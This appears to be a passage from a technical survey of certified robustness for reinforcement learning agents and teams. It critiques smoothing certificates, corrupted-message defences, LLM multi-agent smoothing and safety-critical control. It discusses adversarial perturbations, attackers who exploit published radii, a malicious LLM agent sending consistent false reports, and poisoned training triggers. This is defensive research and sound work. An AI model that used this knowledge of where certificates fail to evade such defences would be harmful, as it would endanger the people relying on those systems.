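All these agents use one noise scale throughout an episode. For image classifiers, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses a separate noise scale for each input. The paper proves that if the chosen scale is constant within a radius R_σ of the input, and the classification has a certified radius R_c at that scale, the combined certificate holds up to the smaller of the two radii.

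A second smoothed network chooses the scale, so its certified radius provides R_σ. The error probabilities of the two certificates add up. On CIFAR-10, the method achieved relative improvements over earlier input-dependent methods of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75. It needs about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

No published work appears to test this method on reinforcement learning agents. It should carry over directly to action certificates, since each state is a separate classification with fresh noise. The agent could use little noise when it needs to see the ball precisely and more noise at other times.

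A reward certificate is harder to adapt to a varying noise scale. If the agent chooses the scale from the observation before adding noise, the attacker can influence the choice, and the theorem of Kumar and colleagues no longer applies. The agent could choose the scale from earlier noisy observations, but an attacker with a budget B for the whole episode could wait for the steps with the least noise. A general guarantee would therefore have to use B/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest noise scale. Varying the noise could still raise the certified return by improving the agent's play, but the extra noise at other steps would not increase the attack budget the agent can withstand.

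## How team certification uses the single-agent bounds

In a cooperative team, several agents act at the same time and share one reward, and an attacker may perturb each agent's observations. The simplest certificate treats the whole team as one agent and reuses the theorem for adaptive attackers. Certifying each agent separately gives more detail but requires many more statistical tests.

### The team as one large agent

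We can treat a team of N agents acting for H steps as a single agent by joining their observations at each step into one vector and their actions into one joint action. If every agent adds its own Gaussian noise with the same σ, the joined vector receives exactly the noise that policy smoothing requires. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues holds for any policy, so each agent may use only its own part of the vector, or send the others messages based on its noisy observation. The CDF and percentile bounds therefore apply to the team's return without a new proof.

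Only the budget changes. An attacker who perturbs each agent's observation by ε at every step reaches a total squared norm of NHε², so

B = ε√(NH).

The table shows the effect on a team that succeeds in 99% of its noisy episodes, with σ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and 100 steps.

| Agents | Episode budget | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ | 0.91 |
| 4 | 2σ | 0.63 |
| 10 | 3.2σ | 0.20 |

In the worst case, the factor √N is unavoidable, just as √H is. The earlier example, in which the reward depends on the sum of all actions, shows this for a team if the sum includes every agent's actions.

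An attacker who can perturb only some agents has a smaller budget. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes small perturbations of all agents from larger perturbations of a single agent. An episode budget B covers both kinds of attack as long as the total norm stays below B. If the attacker can perturb any m agents at each step, then B = ε√(mH), regardless of team size.

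When all agents use the same camera image, the team should add one noise sample to the image before distributing it. The attack then counts once, so B = ε√H. If each agent adds its own noise to a copy of the image, the same attack shifts N noise samples, so it counts N times.

The theorem also holds if the attacker sees the first agent's noise before perturbing the second agent's observation in the same time step, because we can treat each agent's observation as a separate step of the exchange.

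The reward bounds already covered teams, as the argument above shows, although Kumar and colleagues mention teams only as future work and Mu and colleagues write that all earlier certificates work only for single agents. The reward bounds do not show which agents' actions are safe in a given state, which is what Mu and colleagues set out to certify.

### Joint votes and separate votes

The agents choose actions by voting. In each state, the method adds noise to all observations 10,000 times and records the team's joint action each time. The first version of the method counts the votes for each joint action and computes the classifier radius from the two highest counts. If a binomial test finds no significant difference between these counts, the radius is zero.

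Votes for joint actions split quickly as the team grows. A team of four agents with five actions each has 625 joint actions. Even if each agent independently chooses its top action with probability 0.9, all four do so with a probability of only 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

The second version counts each agent's votes separately, using the same noisy runs. This gives a radius d_n for each agent n, and the smallest of them is the radius for the state:

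D = min(d_1, d_2, …, d_N).

The next table compares the two versions for agents with two actions and a top probability of 0.9, assuming all probabilities are known exactly. The joint radius depends on how the tester bounds the probability of the runner-up joint action. The simple bound assigns all remaining probability to the runner-up. The better bound, which Mu and colleagues use, takes the runner-up's own probability, 0.9³ × 0.1 ≈ 0.07 for four agents.

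| Agents | Probability of the top joint action | Joint radius, simple bound | Joint radius, better bound | Smallest separate radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.28σ | 1.28σ | 1.28σ |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.88σ | 1.11σ | 1.28σ |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.40σ | 0.93σ | 1.28σ |
| 10 | 0.35 | none | 0.69σ | 1.28σ |

The joint radius limits the norm of all agents' perturbations combined, while the separate radius limits each agent's perturbation. For four agents perturbed equally, the joint radius of 0.93σ allows 0.46σ per agent, and the simple bound allows only 0.20σ. The separate radius of 1.28σ allows perturbations of that size to all four agents at once, for a total norm of 2.56σ. Mu and colleagues sometimes describe the joint radius as if it applied to each agent, but their proof covers only the total norm.

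If each agent acts only on its own observation, separate voting is never worse than joint voting. The joint radius cannot exceed the smallest separate radius, because multiplying the probabilities of an agent's two most likely actions by the same factor below one always brings their Φ⁻¹ values closer together.

When agents communicate, a perturbation of one agent's observation can change another agent's action, so each agent's radius has to cover every observation that influences that agent.

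### Importance factors and the false discovery rate

Each separate radius can be wrong with probability α, so the chance of at least one error in a state is up to Nα. Over T steps, there are NT radii. Mu and colleagues note that testing each agent at α/N would solve the problem within a state, but they consider such corrections too conservative. Their alternative has four parts:

1. For each agent, compute a p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least as many votes for its top action if that action's true probability were only one half.
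2. Multiply the p-value by an importance factor for the agent.
3. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the results. It sorts them from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kα/N, and accepts the first k agents.
4. Remove the other agents, and take the smallest radius among those that remain.

The importance factor comes from COMA, a method for training teams. It compares the team's Q-value with the average Q-value when agent n's action varies as it does under noise:

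w_n = Q(s, a) − Σ P(agent n chooses a′) · Q(s, a with a′ for agent n).

The sum runs over all actions a′ of agent n. The idea is to give less weight to an agent whose action hardly affects the team's reward.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of errors among the accepted agents. This is weaker than a guarantee that every accepted agent is safe, and one wrong agent can be enough to cause a collision. Suppose a team has ten agents and α = 0.01. Five have nearly unanimous votes, and the other five have a top action with a true probability of exactly one half. The expected share of errors is then 0.5%, but the procedure wrongly accepts at least one agent in about 3% of cases.

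Multiplying the p-value by the importance factor w removes even the weaker guarantee. When the agent should fail the test, a valid p-value falls below α with probability at most α. After the multiplication, this probability can rise to α/w, which is 10% for α = 0.01 and w = 0.1. With the same α and w = 0.01, the agent always passes. If the agent's most frequent action has a lower Q-value than its alternatives, w is negative, so the product is also negative and the agent passes regardless of its votes. The result also depends on the units of the reward, since doubling every reward doubles w.

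Valid weighted versions of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure divide the p-values by non-negative weights that average one and do not depend on the votes being tested. The importance factors meet none of these conditions.

Mu and colleagues say that their weighting was inspired by selective hypothesis testing, methods for testing only a chosen subset of hypotheses. They do not prove that the weighting preserves the error rate. The proof of their theorem covers each agent separately and uses neither the weights nor the procedure. Mu's 2023 thesis adds proofs for the radii but no further justification for the weights, and no later paper appears to have examined them.

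Removing agents causes a more direct problem. A large importance factor makes the test harder to pass, so the procedure tends to remove important agents whose votes are uncertain. For example, an agent with a p-value of 0.004 and an importance factor of 5 gets a value of 0.02, which fails at α = 0.01. Its own radius would be only about 0.004σ, but once it is removed, the other agents may give the state a radius of σ. A tiny perturbation could then change the action that matters most. Mu and colleagues report that their method ignores agents with little impact, but the printed rule makes it easier for those agents to stay in. Their theorem correctly excludes removed agents from its guarantee, so the resulting radius does not protect the joint action.

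The procedure also corrects the wrong error. It corrects the test of whether an agent's top action has a probability above one half, but the radius depends on how far above one half that probability is. A confidence bound on the probability determines the radius, and the tree search, as printed, computes this bound with error α for each agent, without correcting for the number of agents.

The strict correction reduces the certified radii only slightly. For 10,000 unanimous votes and α = 0.01, the largest possible radius is 3.31σ. Dividing α by 400, for four agents over 100 steps, reduces it to 3.07σ. For an agent whose top action gets 90% of the votes, the radius falls from 1.24σ to 1.21σ. A tester can therefore guarantee all the radii together at 99% confidence and take the minimum over the whole team.

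### Searching for the lowest team return

For the reward certificate, Mu and colleagues adapt the tree search of CROP-LoRE to teams. In each state, the search considers only the top action of each agent whose weighted p-value is at most α, and the two most frequent actions of every other agent. It follows every combination of these actions, so if all the agents' p-values are above α, a team of four has 16 branches per step and a team of ten has 1,024.

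The search computes a radius for every agent in every state it visits, rather than starting from a given budget. It reports the smallest radius and the lowest return at the end of any branch. The importance factors are less of a problem here than in the action certificate, because the minimum still includes the radius of an agent that contributes only one action.

However, the radius for an agent with two possible actions is too large. The algorithm uses σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the lower confidence bound on the two actions' combined share of the votes. Within this radius, the two actions together keep more than half of the votes, but a third action can still get more votes than either of them.

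Suppose the three most frequent actions have shares of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The printed radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.95) ≈ 1.64σ. A perturbation of 1.6σ can raise the third action's share to 0.48 and leave 0.27 and 0.25 for the others. The third action then wins, although the search never explored it. To rule this out, the two actions must keep more than two thirds of the votes, so a sound radius is

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(2/3)) ≈ σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 0.43).

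In the example, this gives 1.21σ. No correction is necessary if each agent has only two actions.

As in CROP-LoRE, the chance of an error grows as the tree search covers more states, but a team of four needs four correct bounds in each state. At α = 0.01, confidence in the whole search can therefore fall below one half after 18 states.

### Results for Checkers and Switch

Mu and colleagues tested teams trained with VDN (value decomposition networks) and QMIX. VDN estimates the value of a joint action by adding up the agents' Q-values. QMIX uses an additional neural network to combine them, which can represent more complex relationships between the agents.

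In Checkers, two agents collect apples and lemons. One agent earns 10 points for each apple and loses 10 for each lemon, while the other earns or loses only 1. The team does best if the second agent leaves the apples to the first and clears the lemons out of its way. In Switch, four agents have to pass through a corridor wide enough for only one. Each earns 5 points for reaching its home, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

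| Team | Radius at σ = 0.03 | Radius at σ = 0.06 | Radius at σ = 0.1 | Certified return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, VDN | 0.0117 | 0.0221 | 0.0309 | 79.84 |
| Checkers, QMIX | 0.0144 | 0.0369 | 0.0384 | 19.96 |
| Switch, VDN | 0.0147 | 0.284 | 0.0360 | 19.4, 14.4 and 14.0 |
| Switch, QMIX | 0.0173 | 0.0233 | 0.0380 | −20 |

The radius of 0.284 for VDN in Switch cannot be correct, because it equals 4.7σ and 10,000 samples can certify at most 3.31σ, or 0.20. Certifying 4.7σ would take about 4.2 million unanimous votes. The intended value is probably 0.0284, which lies between the neighbouring values of 0.0147 and 0.0360. Mu's thesis also gives 0.284.

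The certified return equals the return under a PGD attack in ten of the twelve settings. The two exceptions are both VDN in Switch, where the attack left a return of 19.4 at σ = 0.06 and 14.4 at σ = 0.1. The agreement may only mean that such small perturbations rarely change an action. For QMIX in Switch, the agreement has no practical value, because a team with a return of −20 has already failed.

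Mu and colleagues conclude that VDN earns more reward than QMIX but is less robust. Its radius is smaller in all three Checkers settings, and in two of the three Switch settings if the misprinted value is read as 0.0284. They suggest that one VDN agent can adopt a simple strategy once the other has learned a useful one. In Checkers, the second VDN agent always has a much larger radius than the first, while the two QMIX agents have similar radii at σ = 0.03.

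Mu's later results cover Traffic Junction, a task in which four or ten cars cross an intersection and each can only drive or stop. VDN had the larger radius in three of six settings, so these results do not support a general difference in robustness between VDN and QMIX. The gap between the certified return and the return under attack was largest for ten QMIX agents at σ = 0.1, where the two were −175.45 and −79.

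The Traffic Junction bounds may not be valid, because pruning requires non-negative rewards and all the returns in that environment are negative. The thesis marks only QMIX in Switch as searched without pruning, so the Traffic Junction searches presumably used it. Every path starts with a reward of zero, which is higher than any negative return, so a search with pruning would drop almost every branch after completing the first path.

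The tree search and the stacked-team bound suit different attackers. For VDN in Switch at σ = 0.1, a per-step budget of 0.036 for each of four agents over a 100-step episode corresponds to an episode budget of 0.036 × √400 = 0.72, or 7.2σ. This is far more than the stacked-team bound can certify from 10,000 returns. But an attacker with an episode budget of σ can perturb one agent by 0.1 in a single step. The stacked-team bound covers this attack, while the tree search does not, because 0.1 exceeds its per-step radius of 0.036.

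### Defending against corrupted messages

Agents often send each other messages, and an attacker who controls a message can replace it with anything. Gaussian smoothing gives no guarantee against this attack because the perturbation can be arbitrarily large. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) uses random subsets of messages instead of random noise. Its defence, the ablated message ensemble (AME), predates the certificates of Mu and colleagues.

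Each agent in a team of N receives N − 1 messages, and the attacker can change up to C of them at every step. C must be smaller than (N − 1)/2, so most messages are genuine, but the agent cannot identify which ones. During training, the agent learns a base policy that acts on its own observations and k randomly chosen messages. In use, it runs this policy on every possible subset of k messages. It then takes the action that the policy outputs for the most subsets or, if actions are continuous, the median across subsets of each number in the action.

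The table shows the number of subsets for ten agents and two corrupted messages.

| Messages per subset (k) | All subsets | Without corrupted messages | With at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | 15 |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | 49 |

With k = 2, the attacker influences 15 votes. If the winning action has at least 16 votes, at least one came from a clean subset. The agent can check this condition at every step. For continuous actions, clean subsets must form a majority, so that each number in the median action lies between the lowest and highest values they suggest. The largest k that gives clean subsets a majority is 2. A larger k gives the base policy more information but lets each corrupted message influence more subsets.

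The certificate involves no sampling error because the agent evaluates every subset, but it is weaker than an action certificate because the attacker may still change the action. If 17 of the 21 clean subsets choose "right" and 4 choose "left", the attacker's 15 votes make "left" win by 19 to 17. The certificate still holds because some clean subsets also chose "left". Proving that the attack cannot change the action would require one action to have at least 34 of the 36 votes before the attack.

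Sun, Zheng and colleagues also derive a reward certificate for discrete actions. If the voting condition holds at every step, the return under attack is at least the lowest return the base policy can get with clean random subsets, because the base policy could have taken the same actions by drawing the right subset each time.

They suggest estimating this lowest return by running the base policy during training, but the estimate can be far too high. Suppose the base policy picks a harmful action on six of the 36 subsets, and the action causes an accident only if the agent takes it ten times in a row. Ten random draws in a row would all produce that action about once in 60 million attempts. But if the six subsets are all the pairs from four genuine messages, an attacker who corrupts two other messages can make the harmful action win by 21 votes to 15 at every step.

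For continuous actions, the guaranteed loss is at most

(D_R + γ·V_max·D_P)/(1 − γ),

where V_max is the largest possible absolute value of the discounted return. D_R and D_P are the largest differences in immediate reward and in the probabilities of the next state between two actions in the permitted range. D_P adds up the differences over all next states, so it equals 2 if two actions always lead to different states. In a deterministic environment, even slightly different torques usually do, and the bound is then useless. With random transitions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and D_R = D_P = 0.01, the possible loss is 100, which is the whole range of returns.

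The experiments measured returns under attack but did not compute certified returns. In FoodCollector, nine agents search for food of their own colour, and in InventoryManager, ten distributors restock products for 300 buyers. The attacks included a learned attacker trained to minimise the victim's reward. Ordinary agents and agents with adversarial training sometimes did worse under attack than agents that ignored all messages. With k = 2, AME agents earned about as much with one or two corrupted messages as with none. They also did better than the ordinary and adversarially trained agents with three corrupted messages, where the guarantee no longer applies.

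For large teams, the agent can evaluate a random sample of subsets, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability at each step. In the example with ten agents and continuous actions, this probability is 58% for one subset and 66% for five, so the guarantee is very unlikely to hold throughout a long episode. In FoodCollector, an agent that evaluated one subset still outperformed an ordinary agent under attack.

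### Team defences since 2023

Later work on corrupted messages has mostly focused on improving performance under attack. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023), agents estimate how reliable each message is and give less weight to suspicious ones. The paper proves that a message's effect on the probability of the action it most recommends changes monotonically with its weight. This result does not bound the damage if an attacker deceives the reliability estimator. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) distributes communication more evenly across channels and still uses AME as its certifiable baseline.

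For perturbed observations, *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* computes separate radii for four robots but does not combine them into a team certificate. The paper describes how one robot's wrong move can block a neighbour and stop the whole team. Its mean radius of 0.141 averages over 1,500 states, so it gives no guarantee for the weakest robot in a particular state. Each robot observes 75 numbers, and changing all of them by 0.2, as in one of the paper's attacks, gives a perturbation of norm 1.73, about twelve times the mean radius.

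*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies randomized smoothing to teams of language-model agents that each hold a number between 0 and 1 and try to agree on a common value. At each step, an agent adds Gaussian noise to its own number and its neighbours' reports, queries its language model several times and averages the answers after removing the most extreme ones. It draws more samples if the first answers vary widely.

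The theorem divides the possible answers into regions and applies the classifier radius to the two most likely regions. This certifies which region gets the most votes, but the agent acts on the average of the answers. If 60% of the answers are 0.1 and 40% are 0.9, the average is about 0.4, which may belong to neither region. The radius also limits the combined ℓ2 norm of the errors in all reports, so if four neighbours each misreport by δ, the total perturbation is 2δ.

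Hu and colleagues argue intuitively that smoothing protects the whole network because repeated queries filter out false information as if it were noise. This can work for occasional hallucinations, which differ from one query to the next. But a malicious agent can report the same false number every time, and averaging over noise then gives a stable answer based on that number.

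## What the guarantees leave out in safety-critical control

Controllers for cars, drones and power grids run for much longer than an Atari episode, and a single failure can be irreversible. Both facts weaken the certificates, as do gaps between the simulator and the real machine and attacks that do not fit the assumed budget.

### Long episodes

Over H steps, a per-step budget of ε adds up to an episode budget of ε√H, so a given noise scale protects less as the episode gets longer. If ε = 0.1σ and an agent succeeds in 95% of its noisy episodes, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues guarantees a success probability of 74% for episodes of 100 steps, 36% for 400 steps and 1% for 1,600 steps. A controller that acts 50 times per second takes 1,600 steps in 32 seconds.

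These figures are optimistic, because a longer episode also gives an agent more chances to fail without an attack. The next table assumes the agent gets through each 100 steps with probability 0.95. The last column shows the best remedy, which is to certify every 100 steps separately and multiply the results.

| Steps | Success without attack | One certificate for the episode | A certificate for every 100 steps |
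|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 400 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 1,600 | 0.44 | 0.00002 | 0.008 |

Certifying each segment separately is valid only if the agent has a 95% chance of success from every state in which a segment can begin, including states the attacker has steered it into. Test episodes from ordinary starting positions do not show this. Making the agent more reliable helps more than certifying segments separately. If it fails in one of a million 1,600-step episodes without an attack, the theorem guarantees a success probability of 0.77 under attack.

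The actual damage may also be much smaller than the bound allows, because feedback corrects earlier errors. For example, a robot holding its position on a line might move back at each step by half the position error it observes. An attacker who shifts every reading by ε pushes the robot off by 0.5ε after one step and 0.75ε after two, but never by more than ε. A reward certificate cannot reflect this correction, because it is computed only from the results of whole episodes. Its worst case is a system that accumulates errors, such as a robot that estimates its position by summing its measured movements.

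### Rare disasters

An agent can have a high mean return and still crash occasionally. If an agent gets a return of 100 for a safe trip and 0 for a crash, and it crashes once in 1,000 trips, its mean return is 99.9. That is higher than the mean return of a slower agent that never crashes and always gets 99.8.

If an agent crashes with probability q without an attack, the upper-bound form of the theorem directly limits its crash probability under attack to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + B/σ). The table shows this limit for three values of q, along with the number of consecutive crash-free episodes needed to show with 95% confidence that the crash rate without an attack is at most q.

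| Crash rate without attack | Crash-free episodes needed | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.33% | 4.3% | 24% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 0.009% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 0.0002% | 0.015% | 0.45% |

At the speed measured for Freeway, three million episodes take 47 days on one graphics card. Three million one-minute test flights with a single drone would take almost six years nonstop. To guarantee a crash rate of at most one in a million under an attack with B = 2σ, the rate without an attack must be below about 7 in a trillion, and showing this takes about 400 billion crash-free episodes.

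Simulations can run in parallel, and importance sampling can reduce how many are needed by making crashes more frequent and correcting for this afterwards. But importance sampling works well only if the tester knows roughly how crashes happen. The sample may still miss a kind of crash that nobody anticipated.

Li and colleagues certify the exponential utility instead of the mean, because existing certificates mostly ignore risk aversion. How strongly the utility reflects rare crashes depends on the parameter β. For the agent that crashes once in 1,000 trips, the utility is 99.8 with β = −0.01, almost the same as the mean, and 68.6 with β = −0.1. An operator who wants to know how often the agent may crash will find the direct bound on the crash probability easier to interpret.

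### Simulators

The test episodes have to come from the environment where the agent will act. If they come from a simulator, the certificate covers only attacks on the agent in that simulator.

A tester who can bound the gap between the simulated and real success rates can subtract it before applying the theorem. If the agent succeeds in 99% of simulated episodes but the real rate may be up to four percentage points lower, the guaranteed success probability falls from 0.91 to 0.74 at B = σ, and from 0.63 to 0.36 at B = 2σ. Small simulator errors can add up over an episode. If the simulator's next-state probabilities are off by 0.0001 at each step, the success rate over 1,000 steps can be off by as much as 0.1. For a crash rate of one in a million, no realistic simulator is accurate enough for this correction to help.

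Testing on the real machine avoids the problem, since the smoothed agent only has to run with its own noise. If a drone completes 300 test flights in a row, its success rate is at least 99% at 95% confidence, and the theorem guarantees a success rate of 0.91 under any attack with B = σ. This holds only if later flights take place under the same conditions. Stronger wind, a heavier load or a worn motor changes the environment, and the test flights no longer support the certificate. CROP-LoRE cannot use real test flights because its search has to return to earlier states.

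### Noise in the control loop

In a feedback loop, the smoothing noise moves the machine. Under a single-draw policy, the position-holding robot never stops moving, because it reacts to a new noise sample at every step. Its position varies with a standard deviation of 0.58σ, or about 12 centimetres for σ = 20 centimetres. If it corrects only a tenth of the observed error at each step, the standard deviation falls to 0.23σ, but the robot then needs seven steps instead of one to halve the displacement from a gust of wind. Smoothing therefore makes the controller either shaky or slow, unless the machine has time to average many readings.

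How much noise a controller tolerates depends on its training. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) tested simulated driving agents trained to limit a safety cost, adding noise of 1% to 10% of the observation range to their observations. With constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard method for such training, the cost rose from about 2 without noise to more than 10 at low noise levels. Adding predictive safety representations to CPO kept the cost below 3 at all tested levels. The study did not certify the agents.

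Averaging a policy's actions over noisy observations makes them less jittery, but the average of several good actions can be a bad one. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a simulated quadrotor that can pass obstacles through either of two gaps. Noisy copies of its observation produce two groups of actions, one for each gap. Averaging them after removing outliers steers the quadrotor towards the obstacle between the gaps. Taking the median of each component of the action, as S-PPO does, can fail similarly, because the medians of different components may come from different routes.

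Their clustered method has three steps:

1. Draw noisy copies of the observation and sort the resulting actions into clusters.
2. Remove the outliers in each cluster and average the remaining actions.
3. Pick one of these averages at random, with a probability proportional to the size of its cluster.

In 100 simulated flights from the same starting point, the quadrotor crashed 36 times without smoothing, 41 times with ordinary averaging and 10 times with the clustered method. The abstract gives a reduction in collisions of 90% compared with ordinary smoothing, whereas these counts amount to 76%. (The larger figure may refer to an average over 100 such batches.)

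The clustered method also has a certificate. It puts a box around most of the actions in each cluster and applies the classifier bound to the probability of landing in each box. This gives a lower limit on the probability that the chosen action stays in one of the boxes when an attacker changes the observation by up to a given radius. The limit weakens as the number of clusters grows. As Figueiredo and colleagues point out, the certificate covers a single control output, not the whole flight. The drop from 41 crashes to 10 is therefore an experimental result, not a guarantee.

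The same study tested a component of a self-driving car that predicts whether an oncoming driver will wait or turn left across its path. The car drove on if the predicted probability that the other driver would wait exceeded 95%. Both vehicles would have gone in 16.5% of 200 recorded situations with trimmed averaging, 7.5% with plain averaging and 2.5% with clusters. Averaging merges the two possible behaviours and makes the prediction too confident. But the rate of dangerous decisions also falls if the car goes less often, and would be zero if it always waited.

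### Tests on vehicles, robots and power grids

Wu and colleagues tested CROP in Highway, where the agent receives a table with one row for its own car and four for the nearest vehicles. Each row contains two position values, two velocity values and an indicator. The agent can change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. CARRL did best on all of CROP's certificates at small noise scales. At large noise scales, RadialRL had the best reward bounds, while the version of SA-MDP trained with attacks kept its actions consistent over a wide range of noise.

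Ordinary failures can exceed the budget even with the table of positions and speeds, which is much simpler than a camera image. If the perception system misses a car and its presence indicator changes from 1 to 0, this change alone has a norm of 1. CARRL's budget in the same experiments was 0.05.

Wang and colleagues used noise scales from 0.4 to 2.0 in Highway, and those at the upper end are large enough to cover a norm of 1. But at σ = 2.0, the noise on the indicator is twice the difference between a car and an empty row. An agent that still earns a good return at that scale may be making little use of what it observes. Wang and colleagues also see obstacles to practical use in that certified returns fall quickly to zero as the budget grows and are well below the return without noise.

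In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, the strongest attack reduced the success rate of an ordinary team of simulated robots from 95.8% to 2.5%. The best defended team reached 95.0% without an attack and 77.5% in the worst test, but the certified radii do not cover it because it runs without smoothing noise.

For power grids, *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) assumes the same kind of attacker, who can change the measured state within a norm bound. It defends the controller by training it on attacked measurements, which gives no proven limit on the damage.

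Robots controlled by large models are another possible application. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) certifies models that take images and text and produce text. A second classifier maps each answer to one of a few categories, such as the commands of a service robot, and the theorem for classifiers then applies to the category. The certificate can account for the second classifier's errors if their rate has a known limit. Seferis and colleagues also find that they can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual with little loss, which matters because each sample requires a run of a large model. This action certificate covers one command, so it does not bound what happens over a whole task.

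### Attacks that do not fit the budget

The certificates hold only for small changes to the observations, and a blocked sensor causes a large one. Turning a grey 84 by 84 image with pixel values of 0.5 completely black is a perturbation of norm 42, or 420σ at σ = 0.1. Even a black patch of 10 by 10 pixels reaches 50σ. A slightly shifted camera can have a similar effect. If an image contains a sharp vertical edge between black and white, moving the image sideways by one pixel switches 84 pixels between black and white, which gives a norm of 9.2. Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates based on norms are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

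The ReCePS certificate for altered actions also covers a limited number of completely replaced observations, but not a camera that stays blocked for most of an episode.

An attacker can also change the environment itself, for example by stepping in front of a robot, braking a car suddenly, or damaging a motor. The agent may observe the true state perfectly and still react badly. The theorem compares episodes in the same environment with and without false observations, so it does not bound the effect of such changes.

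An attacker who poisons the training data can teach the agent to misbehave when it sees a trigger, such as a yellow square in the corner of the image. The certificate holds however the network was trained, so a trigger within the budget cannot push the return below the certified value. A trigger that exceeds the budget can still push the return below that value, and it may never appear in the test episodes.

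The choice of norm matters even for small changes to observations. Cullen and colleagues show that if an attacker can change every number in an input of d numbers by the same amount, a Euclidean radius r only guarantees protection against changes of up to r/√d per number. For one 84 by 84 image and r = 0.1, this is 0.0012 per pixel, or less than a third of a grey level.

The norm can also combine readings measured in different units. In CartPole, the same budget of 0.1 allows an error of 0.1 in the cart's position or 0.1 radians in the pole's angle, although the angle error is far more dangerous. A designer can correct this by rescaling the readings before adding noise, so that equal numbers represent equally plausible sensor errors.

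### Guarantees that need no noise

Noise-free methods avoid the shaking and the sampling error. In return, they need to know more about the network or the machine.

CARRL calculates a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all observations within ε of the one it receives, and takes the action with the highest lower bound. If the Q-value is between 2 and 9 for action A and between 4 and 5 for action B, CARRL chooses B. Kumar and colleagues note that this guarantee covers the network's estimate of future reward, not the reward itself. If the network overestimates B, the choice may be bad even without an attack.

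SA-MDP can prove that an action stays the same in a given state by propagating bounds through the network. Unlike the smoothing certificates, this proof has no error probability.

Reachability analysis computes a set containing every state the machine can reach under any allowed disturbance, and checks whether this set includes an accident. For the position-holding robot without smoothing noise, it would confirm that the error never exceeds ε. For a neural network, the calculation has to overestimate the set, and the overestimate can grow at every step. If each step makes the set 10% wider than it should be, and these errors compound, the set is about 117 times as wide as it should be after 50 steps. Figueiredo and colleagues count reachability analysis among the methods with strong guarantees whose computing demands often limit their use.

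A control barrier function h is positive in safe states and reaches zero at the edge of danger. A safety filter checks each action before the machine carries it out and changes it if necessary, so that

h(next state) ≥ (1 − c) · h(current state),

where c is between 0 and 1. If h is the distance to a wall, the robot is 2 metres away and c = 0.1, the next distance has to be at least 1.8 metres. The robot can approach the wall ever more slowly, but it never hits it. This works for any agent and any length of episode, but someone has to find a suitable h and a reliable model of the machine's motion.

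An ordinary filter also relies on its sensors, and false readings can make the wall appear farther away than it is. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) addresses severe sensor attacks on robots. In simulations and in experiments with a real drone, its filter kept the drone out of unsafe regions while one of two sensor units was under attack.

| Method | What it proves | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| CARRL | Worst-case Q-value of each action, as estimated by the network | Works only for small inputs |
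| SA-MDP bounds | The action in one state stays the same | One uncertified step ends the guarantee on the return |
| Reachability analysis | The machine never reaches an unsafe state | Cost and excess width grow with the network and the episode |
| Control barrier function | A filter keeps the machine in safe states | Needs a model of the motion and a correct estimate of the state |
| Smoothed reward certificate | Probability of success, or the mean return, under attack | Weakens with the budget and the length of the episode |

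A designer can add a safety filter to a smoothed agent and keep the reward certificate, because the theorem of Kumar and colleagues treats the agent and its environment as a black box that can include the filter. The certificate holds as long as the filter uses either the same noisy observations or sensors that the attacker cannot reach. A filter that acts on attacked readings without noise would invalidate it.

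### Certified robustness and security

Cullen and colleagues argue in their position paper that certified robustness does not yet make a system secure, partly because attacked inputs can also have certificates. An agent calculates the radius around the observation it receives, which an attacker may already have changed. If the attacker's perturbation is known to be smaller than the radius, the agent takes the same action as it would for the true observation. Without a known limit on the perturbation, a large radius does not show whether an attack has taken place.

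Their example of an uninformative certificate is a classifier that gives the same answer with probability 0.75 for every input. It has a certified radius of 0.67σ everywhere but is useless. This objection is weaker for reward certificates, because an agent that always takes the same action usually gets a low return, so its certified return is also low. The usefulness of a reward certificate still depends on whether the reward measures what the operator cares about.

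Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker, because someone who can look up the radius for each input knows where no attack can succeed and can search elsewhere. They therefore recommend giving only trusted users access to the radii. A reward certificate reveals less, since it is a single figure for the whole agent and does not identify its weakest states.

Cullen and colleagues are mainly concerned about how people use the word "guarantee". An operator who believes that a certificate rules out all attacks may neglect other protection, a result they call security theatre. They consider the reply that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but argue that the false confidence can outweigh it. Another reply is that certificates are currently tools for specialists, who understand their limits. They answer that other people make decisions based on the results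 and may not know about the assumptions.

A certificate is more useful when it states its perturbation budget, its test conditions and the events it covers. An engineer who can estimate sensor errors can use the statement "At least 91% of flights succeed if the total sensor error stays below σ", and is unlikely to mistake it for complete protection.

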